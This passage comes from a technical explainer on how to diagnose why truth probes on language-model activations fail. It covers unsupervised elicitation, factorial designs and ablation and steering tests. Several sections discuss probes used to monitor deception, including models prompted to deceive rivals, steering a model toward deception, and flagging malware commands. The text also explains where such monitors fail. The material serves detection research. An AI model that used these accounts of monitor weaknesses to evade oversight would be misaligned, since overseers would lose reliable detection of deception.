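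Natural distractions were also strong. LIAR is a set of political claims with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning, which are uncorrelated. When the prompt was about factual correctness, the predictions of every method except ensembles of principal components matched political leaning better than accuracy. The combined probe failed here too. An 8-billion-parameter model may lack the information needed to judge many of the claims, but that doesn't explain why the probes tracked political leaning. On a set of online comments, when the prompt was about sexual explicitness, every method except one form of prompting tracked toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness or better.

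**Unbalanced training sets.** If every unlabelled claim is correct, the "true" copy is always right, so subtracting the average activation of each group can remove truth along with the answer word. On maths solutions, CCS and the principal component did much worse when every solution was correct than when the data was balanced. The same argument applies when every solution is wrong, but there they did as well as on balanced data, or better.

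The more realistic test used sequences of ten commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. It measures whether a probe can recognise suspicious activity, which relates to truth only through the question in the prompt. With training data that was 99% or 100% safe, supervised training on the number comparisons reached an AUROC of 0.87 on the larger model, and no other method exceeded 0.75. Adding the CCS loss to the supervised loss therefore lowered the AUROC by at least 0.12. On the smaller model, the number comparisons alone gave only 0.67.

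*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the same work, attributes the poor results on balanced command data partly to prominent features such as length. Safe and malicious sequences were about equally long, so length couldn't predict the label, but an unsupervised probe could still learn to separate sequences by length.

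**Questions with no factual answer.** The last dataset mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method should give the opinions intermediate scores. If $G$ is the set of scores on maths and $P$ the set on politics, with means $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$, the measure is

$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac12\text{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12\text{Var}(G) + \tfrac12\text{Var}(P) + \tfrac14(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

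If the means are equal and the variances are 1 for maths and 0.04 for politics, it is 0.96. If the two sets of scores have the same distribution, it is 0.5. If both variances are 1 but the means are 4 apart, it is 0.1, because the probe mostly separates maths from politics.

Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths, but no method without access to the correct labels reached a relative confidence of 0.6. CCS mostly learned to distinguish the two subjects. One prompting method learned to classify all politically liberal answers as correct.

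Canavan and colleagues conclude that no method was reliable on any of the three challenges. The combined probe only sometimes beat the others.

The result is strong evidence against this particular combination but weaker evidence against combined training in general. The labelled half of the loss used number comparisons, and Garg's text classifier reached 0.99 on those without access to a model, so such labels do little to rule out features other than truth. Adding other simple datasets made little difference in a preliminary test, but none of the conditions included labelled examples where truth and the distraction conflict.

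### What the theorem leaves open to other methods

The theorem applies to the CCS loss, which scores each pair separately. Labels and constraints that link different questions reduce the number of rules that fit. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible rules. Labels for four of them leave 64, and requiring two of the remaining questions to have the same answer leaves 32. Similarly, requiring exactly one of three statements to be true reduces the possible combinations of answers from eight to three. A linear probe restricts the choice further because it can express only rules that are linearly readable from the activations.

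What matters is whether these restrictions exclude the rival that the probe would otherwise learn:

| Rival | What can exclude it | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| An inserted word | The same question with each word, required to get the same score | Consistency between "Yes" and "No" |
| A random opinion in the prompt | The same question with opposite opinions, required to get the same score | Consistency between "Yes" and "No" |
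| The beliefs of a coherent character | Labelled questions on which the character is wrong | Any purely logical constraint |

The last row is the hardest case. Farquhar and colleagues expect capable models to simulate other agents, whose beliefs can be as logically consistent as the model's own. Adding more logical constraints doesn't solve this problem, but labels can help. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a probe on conflicts between truth and instructions, without using a consistency loss, and it reached 0.98 on replies from characters with false beliefs. The probe depended on questions with known answers, so a character who is wrong only about questions that nobody can answer would still go undetected.

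### Signs that the constraint selected truth

A higher score on an ordinary test set doesn't show that a probe tracks truth. Suppose a professor's opinion matches the right answer on 80% of a balanced test set. A probe that reads only the opinion has an AUROC of 0.80. If a constraint raises a probe's AUROC from 0.70 to 0.80, it may have moved the probe towards truth or towards the professor's opinion. The other 20% of the questions can distinguish the two, because a perfect truth probe has an AUROC of 1 on them and the opinion probe has an AUROC of 0.

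It helps to score the same frozen probes against both sets of labels, and to vary the rival's prominence while the right answers stay the same. Farquhar and colleagues did the latter by repeating Alice's opinion up to seven times. The two explanations then predict different results:

| Test | If the constraint selects truth | If it selects a prominent feature |
|---|---|---|
| Score on questions where truth and the rival disagree | Truth AUROC rises | Truth AUROC stays low or falls |
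| Make the rival more prominent in the training prompts and retrain | The gain remains | The gain shrinks or reverses |
| Ask about a different property of the same statements and retrain | Scores follow the question | Scores follow the same feature as before |
| Replace each negation with one from another statement in the consistency loss | Most of the gain disappears | Much of the gain may remain |

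The last test is the least decisive, because a rival such as a character's opinion can also be consistent across correct pairs. The strongest evidence would be a gain on several kinds of disagreement that were not used to choose the constraint, its strength or the layer. None of the experiments by Canavan and colleagues showed such a gain for the combined probe across all their tests.

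## Running the tests together and judging the cause

A probe can fail for two reasons at once. If it is too simple and also has too few labels, fixing only one of these problems may change little because the other still limits the probe. Zhu and colleagues point out that two probes in a comparison usually differ in only one respect, so that nothing else can explain a difference in their results. This is sensible for a single comparison, but a series of such comparisons from the same baseline never tests two changes together.

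### A failure with two causes

The probe errors in this example are invented:

| Probe | 1,000 labels | 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| MLP | 0.31 | 0.14 |

Starting from the linear probe with 1,000 labels, adding labels lowers the error by 0.02 and switching to an MLP raises it by 0.01, but making both changes lowers it by 0.16. The linear probe is already close to the best a linear probe can do, so more labels can't help it much. The MLP can express a better boundary but can't find it with 1,000 labels. Someone who only tested each change separately would conclude that neither labels nor capacity matters, and might blame the language model.

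Making the changes one after the other doesn't show which one caused the improvement, because the measured effect of each depends on the order. If you add labels first, the error falls by 0.02, then by another 0.14 when you switch to the MLP. If you switch to the MLP first, the error rises by 0.01, then falls by 0.17 when you add the labels.

The interaction measures how much the effect of one change depends on the other. Here it is the effect of the extra labels on the MLP minus their effect on the linear probe:

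$$I = (0.14 - 0.31) - (0.28 - 0.30) = -0.17 + 0.02 = -0.15$$

If the interaction between the two changes is zero, each change has the same effect on the error with or without the other. If it is negative, the two changes together lower the error by more than the sum of their separate effects.

An interaction can also come from the scale used to measure error. Suppose more labels cut one probe's error from 0.40 to 0.20 and another's from 0.20 to 0.10. The interaction is 0.10 in raw error but zero on a log scale, because both errors halve. In the invented example, the interaction appears on both scales, since the extra labels multiply the linear probe's error by 0.93 and the MLP's by 0.45.

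Real probes show the same pattern. The table gives the change in error when Wu and Wei replaced their single-layer last-token probe with the one that learns weights for the last 64 tokens:

| Qwen2.5 model | 100 labels | 10,000 labels | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | +0.028 | −0.046 | −0.074 |
| 7B | +0.057 | −0.040 | −0.097 |
| 32B | +0.065 | −0.025 | −0.090 |

Learned weights change the error by only −0.009 to +0.020 when averaged over the two label counts, but an average effect near zero doesn't mean a factor is irrelevant.

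### Eight combinations

Adding the consistency constraint as a third factor gives eight combinations. The errors with the constraint are also invented:

| Probe | Constraint | 1,000 labels | 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Off | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Linear | On | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| MLP | Off | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| MLP | On | 0.21 | 0.13 |

Let $l$, $a$ and $c$ be $+1$ for 10,000 labels, the MLP and the constraint, and $-1$ for the alternatives, and let $e$ be the error. Summing over the eight cells gives

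$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{main effect of labels} &= \tfrac14 \sum l\,e \\
\text{labels} \times \text{architecture} &= \tfrac12 \sum l\,a\,e \\
\text{all three} &= \sum l\,a\,c\,e
\end{aligned}
$$

and the other effects follow by swapping letters. A main effect is the average change in error from one factor, taken over all settings of the other two.

| Effect | Value |
|---|---|
| Labels | −0.068 |
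| Architecture | −0.083 |
| Constraint | −0.038 |
| Labels × architecture | −0.115 |
| Labels × constraint | +0.055 |
| Architecture × constraint | −0.035 |
| All three | +0.070 |

The positive interaction between labels and constraint means that each partly substitutes for the other. With the MLP, the constraint lowers the error by 0.10 with 1,000 labels but by only 0.01 with 10,000. You would expect this if the constraint mainly stops a large probe from overfitting a small sample. The constraint's main effect alone would have made it look moderately useful in every condition.

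These numbers are informative only if nothing else differs between the cells. All eight probes should read the same layer and tokens, and the rule for choosing the layer shouldn't favor one of them. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) chose layers by how well the difference of means worked there and then used the same layers for logistic regression, which it acknowledges as a mild bias. As in the four-arm test, the probes without the constraint should still read each statement together with its negation. The exceptions are the penalty and learning rate, which should be chosen separately for each cell using the same search.

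It is also best to choose the test sets before any training. At least three are useful: new examples like the training data, examples from the target data, and examples for which truth and the main rival feature give different labels. The effect of each change should be computed separately for each set, because a change can lower the error on one and raise it on another.

For each seed, you should draw 10,000 labels at random, use 1,000 of them as the smaller set, and train all eight probes on the same draw. You can then compute every effect within a seed and use its spread across seeds as the margin of error. Interactions are noisier than main effects. If the errors in a two-by-two design vary independently between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.02, five seeds give a standard error of 0.009 for a main effect and 0.018 for the interaction. Estimating the interaction as precisely as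 the main effect would take 20 seeds. This is usually feasible, because the language model has to process each statement only once and the probes train on stored activations.

You can resample the test set many times and recompute the effects to estimate the uncertainty from the choice of test items, which seeds don't capture. Items that share a fact should stay together in the resampling. For example, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) resampled whole questions because each question appeared in five conversations.

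### When the labels create the need for a larger probe

Labels and architecture can also interact because of how researchers define the labels. Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tested three explanations for poor transfer in one study: cues that coincide with the labels, probes that are too simple, and missing information. Three models with two to three billion parameters answered trivia questions. The researchers then appended "True" or "False" to each answer and labelled the result by whether that word was right:

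| Model's answer | Appended word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | True | 1 |
| Correct | False | 0 |
| Wrong | True | 0 |
| Wrong | False | 1 |

With equal numbers of each kind, neither the answer nor the appended word alone predicts the label. MLPs trained on these labels transferred better than MLPs trained on ordinary correct-or-wrong labels in five of six tests on new datasets. On HaluEval with Gemma-2-2B, their AUROC was 0.745, compared with 0.654 for MLPs trained on ordinary labels. The MLPs also beat the best linear probes on new trivia questions by 0.05 to 0.10. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the models do represent correctness, and that reading it reliably requires both better labels and a more flexible probe.

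But the labels may be why a flexible probe is needed. The new label is the exclusive-or of the answer's correctness and the appended word, up to sign. A linear probe can predict it only if the model has already combined the two, while an MLP can combine them itself.

An MLP can also combine the appended word with a surface cue, such as answer length. Suppose 70% of correct answers are short and 70% of wrong ones are long. An MLP that scores "short, True" and "long, False" high and the other two combinations low gets an AUROC of 0.70 without any information about correctness. A linear probe given length and the appended word gets 0.50, so the balanced labels block this shortcut for linear probes but not for MLPs. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their MLPs may work this way. Training the same MLP on only the appended word and surface features of the answer would show how much of the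 gain such cues can explain.

Results with ordinary labels support this reading. Wu and Wei replaced the linear classifier on the last token with an MLP of 256 hidden units and trained it on a million statements labelled true or false. Across 13 models, the AUROC changed by −0.001 on average, with a spread of about 0.01. The studies also differ in their models and texts, so the comparison isn't conclusive. A cleaner test would use both kinds of label at the same token and compare the MLP's gain under each.

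In the trivia study, increasing the linear probes' training set from 20,000 examples to 1.2 million closed 41% of the gap to the MLP on one model and 25% on another. But the MLPs were trained only on the full data. Without MLPs trained on fewer examples, we can't tell whether the MLP's advantage depends on the number of labels.

### From pattern to cause

No pattern of results points to only one cause. For each pattern, the table gives the most likely cause, its strongest rival and an experiment that could separate them:

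| Pattern | Most likely cause | Strongest rival explanation | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels help every probe, and the error is still falling | Too few labels | The new labels cover new kinds of statement | Add labels without changing the mix of kinds |
| The MLP helps at both label counts, and extra labels add little | Too little capacity | The MLP works out the answer itself or fits a correlated feature | Test where that feature and truth disagree, and on a model with random weights |
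| More labels and the MLP help only together | The linear probe is too simple, and the MLP needs more labels | The MLP trained badly on the small set | Start the MLP from the linear solution |
| The MLP has a higher training loss than the linear probe | Optimisation failure | The MLP's weight penalty is too strong | Vary the penalty and the learning rate separately |
| The constraint helps with few labels but not with many | It acts as an ordinary penalty | It excludes a rival that the extra labels also exclude | Use mismatched pairs, and add labels that can't exclude the rival |
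| The constraint helps at both label counts, and mismatched pairs don't | The labels left open a feature that violates logic | The probe moved to another consistent feature | Test where truth and that feature disagree |
| Nothing helps, but a ceiling probe succeeds | The training labels don't single out truth | The ceiling probe reads a cue in the target data | Compute the text baseline, then add labelled conflicts to the training set |
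| Nothing helps, and the ceiling probe fails | The model lacks the information at this layer and token | The information is elsewhere, or in a form that none of the probes can read | Try other layers and tokens, then a more capable model |
| A change helps on ordinary tests but hurts where truth and a rival disagree | The probe moved towards the rival | Chance variation in a small test set | Enlarge the set and add another kind of conflict |

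Several rows can apply to the same probe. A larger probe may correct a lack of capacity but also learn a new shortcut, in which case it scores higher on most tests and lower on a few.

A constraint that helps only when labels are few is especially hard to interpret, because its benefit could come from its logic or from ordinary regularisation. Suppose the set of 10,000 labels includes negated statements and the set of 1,000 doesn't. Either the extra labels or the constraint would then rule out a probe that ignores "not", so the constraint wouldn't be needed with the larger set even if its logic mattered. To separate the two explanations, you can add 9,000 labels on affirmative statements only to the smaller set. If the constraint still helps on negated statements and applying it to mismatched pairs doesn't, the benefit comes from the logic. If the benefit disappears, the constraint was probably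 making up for a lack of labels.

Further tests may not settle whether a larger probe is fitting a feature that is merely correlated with truth, because a flexible probe can combine several weak cues into one that nobody has listed.

### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

All of these tests concern what a probe can decode. They don't show that the model uses the same information to produce its output. To test that, researchers change the activations and observe the result. Ablation deletes a direction, and steering adds it. For a direction $v$ of length 1,

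$$h_{\text{ablated}} = h - (v \cdot h)\,v, \qquad h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If $h = (3, 1)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, then $v \cdot h = 2.6$ and the ablated activation is $(1.44, -1.08)$, which has no component along $v$.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains what ablation and steering can show. If ablating a direction destroys a behaviour, the behaviour depended on that direction under the conditions tested, though another feature might take over under other conditions. If steering along a direction produces the behaviour, that direction can be enough to cause it in that context, but the model may not normally produce it that way.

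Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran ablations on a truth probe. They used the general truth direction from *Truth is universal* on Gemma-2-9B, with prompts that told the model to judge factual statements incorrectly. The direction still separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. They also split the activations into features using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and separately by how strongly small changes in them affected the margin between "True" and "False". These are the shares of answers that flipped:

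| What they removed | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features ranked high on both lists | 12.1% |
| The 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

The model always answered "True" or "False" after the ablations, so the flips don't come from garbled output. Removing the features most aligned with the probe had only about half the effect of removing those that ranked high on both lists, even though it took away more than twice as much of the activation. But in a separate comparison, removing 16 features chosen for their contribution to the probe's score, which also depends on how active they are, flipped 17.6% of answers. A probe's weights alone are therefore a poor guide to which features affect the model's answers.

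The ablations are weaker evidence that the model uses truth. On 800 statements, removing the features ranked high on both lists changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and four from "False" to "True". Tiwari and colleagues see this consistent direction as a sign of causal control. But the model had originally answered "True" 710 times and "False" only 90 times, so the flip rates, 12% and 4%, are less lopsided than the counts. Removing a feature also removes its average contribution, which could push the model towards "False" on every statement. Setting each feature to its average value would avoid this, because it removes only the variation between statements.

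Ablating a direction at a single layer can also understate how much the model uses it, since later layers may recover the information from other tokens. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* deletes its direction at three points in every layer to prevent this. As a negative control, it also runs the ablation on a model whose direction had failed an earlier check. If that model's behaviour had changed, it would have meant that the ablation was disrupting the model in general.

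Steering can have a larger effect along the direction of a less accurate probe. In the secret-bit game, Jayabahu steered a model prompted to deceive rivals and measured how often it answered truthfully when the bit was 1. This rate ranged from 0.37 to 0.52 when steering along the direction of the mixed-data probe, which decoded the bit perfectly. It ranged from 0.16 to 0.93 along the direction of the ally-trained probe, which ranked rival trials almost backwards. Neither result shows that the model uses the bit, because a push towards answering "1" on every trial would have the same effect.

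The result also depends on which output you measure. When Bajwa and Poesio steered Llama-3.1-8B towards deception on role-play scenarios, the model became more likely to judge an honest transcript deceptive. Steering along the difference of means at the highest strength produced a shift equal to 35% of the normal gap between honest and deceptive transcripts. But the replies the model wrote under steering hardly became more deceptive. Another language model rated them from 1 to 10, and its ratings never moved more than 1.3 points from the starting value of 6.7.

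If steering with a probe's direction has no effect, the problem may be the probe. Emneby and colleagues chose people's years of birth for their main test because earlier work had already found a direction that changes the model's answer, so the lack of such a direction couldn't explain why their unpenalised probe failed. They saw the same failure in a toy transformer where they could use every possible input sequence, so sampling noise wasn't the only reason for it. They also used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction to produce the right change in output. If such a direction works and the probe's doesn't, the probe has missed what the model uses.

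The steering procedure may also be too weak. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) included a check in which steering at the answer position should have changed the model's answers, but it changed none of 400. The paper therefore treats its steering experiment as uninterpretable rather than as evidence that the model ignores the direction.

A probe used for monitoring doesn't have to pass the ablation and steering tests, because a direction can track truth accurately even if the model's output doesn't depend on it. The tests matter when someone claims the probe has found the representation the model relies on, or wants to use the direction to correct the model.

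### How far a verdict reaches

Each test changes more than the factor it is meant to test. Collecting more labels often adds new kinds of statement. An MLP differs from a linear probe both in what it can express and in how it trains, and a consistency constraint adds unlabelled data along with a penalty. Bhandari and colleagues, for example, changed both the labels and the token.

A null result applies only to the settings tested. Wu and Wei's MLPs gave no improvement with a million labels, but each used only a single token, and learning to weight 64 tokens did help on the same task with 10,000 labels. Steering along the mixed-data direction had almost no effect on Jayabahu's fully deceptive Gemma model at strengths up to 1.35 times the typical size of an activation, but it did affect a similarly deceptive Qwen model at 2.18 times the typical size. Because the models differ, steering at that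 strength might still have failed on Gemma, but the Gemma result doesn't rule out an effect at strengths above those tested.

Human labels may also differ from what the model represents, so the probe that best matches the labels may not be the one that best captures the model's representation. Automatic marking can add errors too. In the trivia study, requests for clarification were marked as wrong answers, and the models made these requests far more often on questions about obscure topics.

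A diagnosis made on labelled data may not hold for unlabelled data. The best kind of probe can change with the data. Bajwa and Poesio found that averaging over tokens worked better than reading the last token for recognising high-stakes situations, but worse for sycophancy. The mixed-data remedy in the secret-bit game needs labelled examples of deception, which people may not have for a model that hasn't been caught deceiving. You can partly test the risk by holding out the hardest labelled questions, making the diagnosis on the rest, and checking whether it holds for the held-out questions. This test provides little evidence about questions too hard for people to label.

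### What to report

A reader should be able to see which explanations the evidence excludes and which remain. That requires:

- **The target and the labels.** What counts as true, where the labels come from, roughly how many are wrong, and which other properties agree with them in the training data.
- **The activations.** The model, prompt, layer and token, and how the researchers chose the last two. Numerical precision and batch size belong here too. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) tested probes on activations extracted with settings different from those used in training. Repeating the whole procedure on the same stored activations reproduced every accuracy exactly, so any differences came from the extraction.
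- **Every cell of the design.** The training and test errors of all combinations, including the ones that did worse, with the settings for each, the number of seeds and what the seeds varied.
- **The reference points.** The text baseline, the ceiling probe and the model's own answers on the same test items.
- **Frozen and refitted probes.** Jayabahu recommends reporting both before attributing a difference between conditions to the model's representation, and reporting the model's behaviour separately for true and false cases.
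- **Interventions.** The strengths tried, the output measured, a positive and a negative control, and whether the model's text stayed coherent.
- **The strongest remaining rival.** The explanation that fits the results almost as well, and the experiment that would tell the two apart.

For the invented example, a suitable conclusion might be: "At layer 16, raising the number of labels from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered the MLP's error by 0.17 and the linear probe's by 0.02. The linear probe is probably too simple, and 1,000 labels are too few for the MLP. We have not ruled out that the MLP uses sentence length, and we tested no statements for which length predicts the wrong label."
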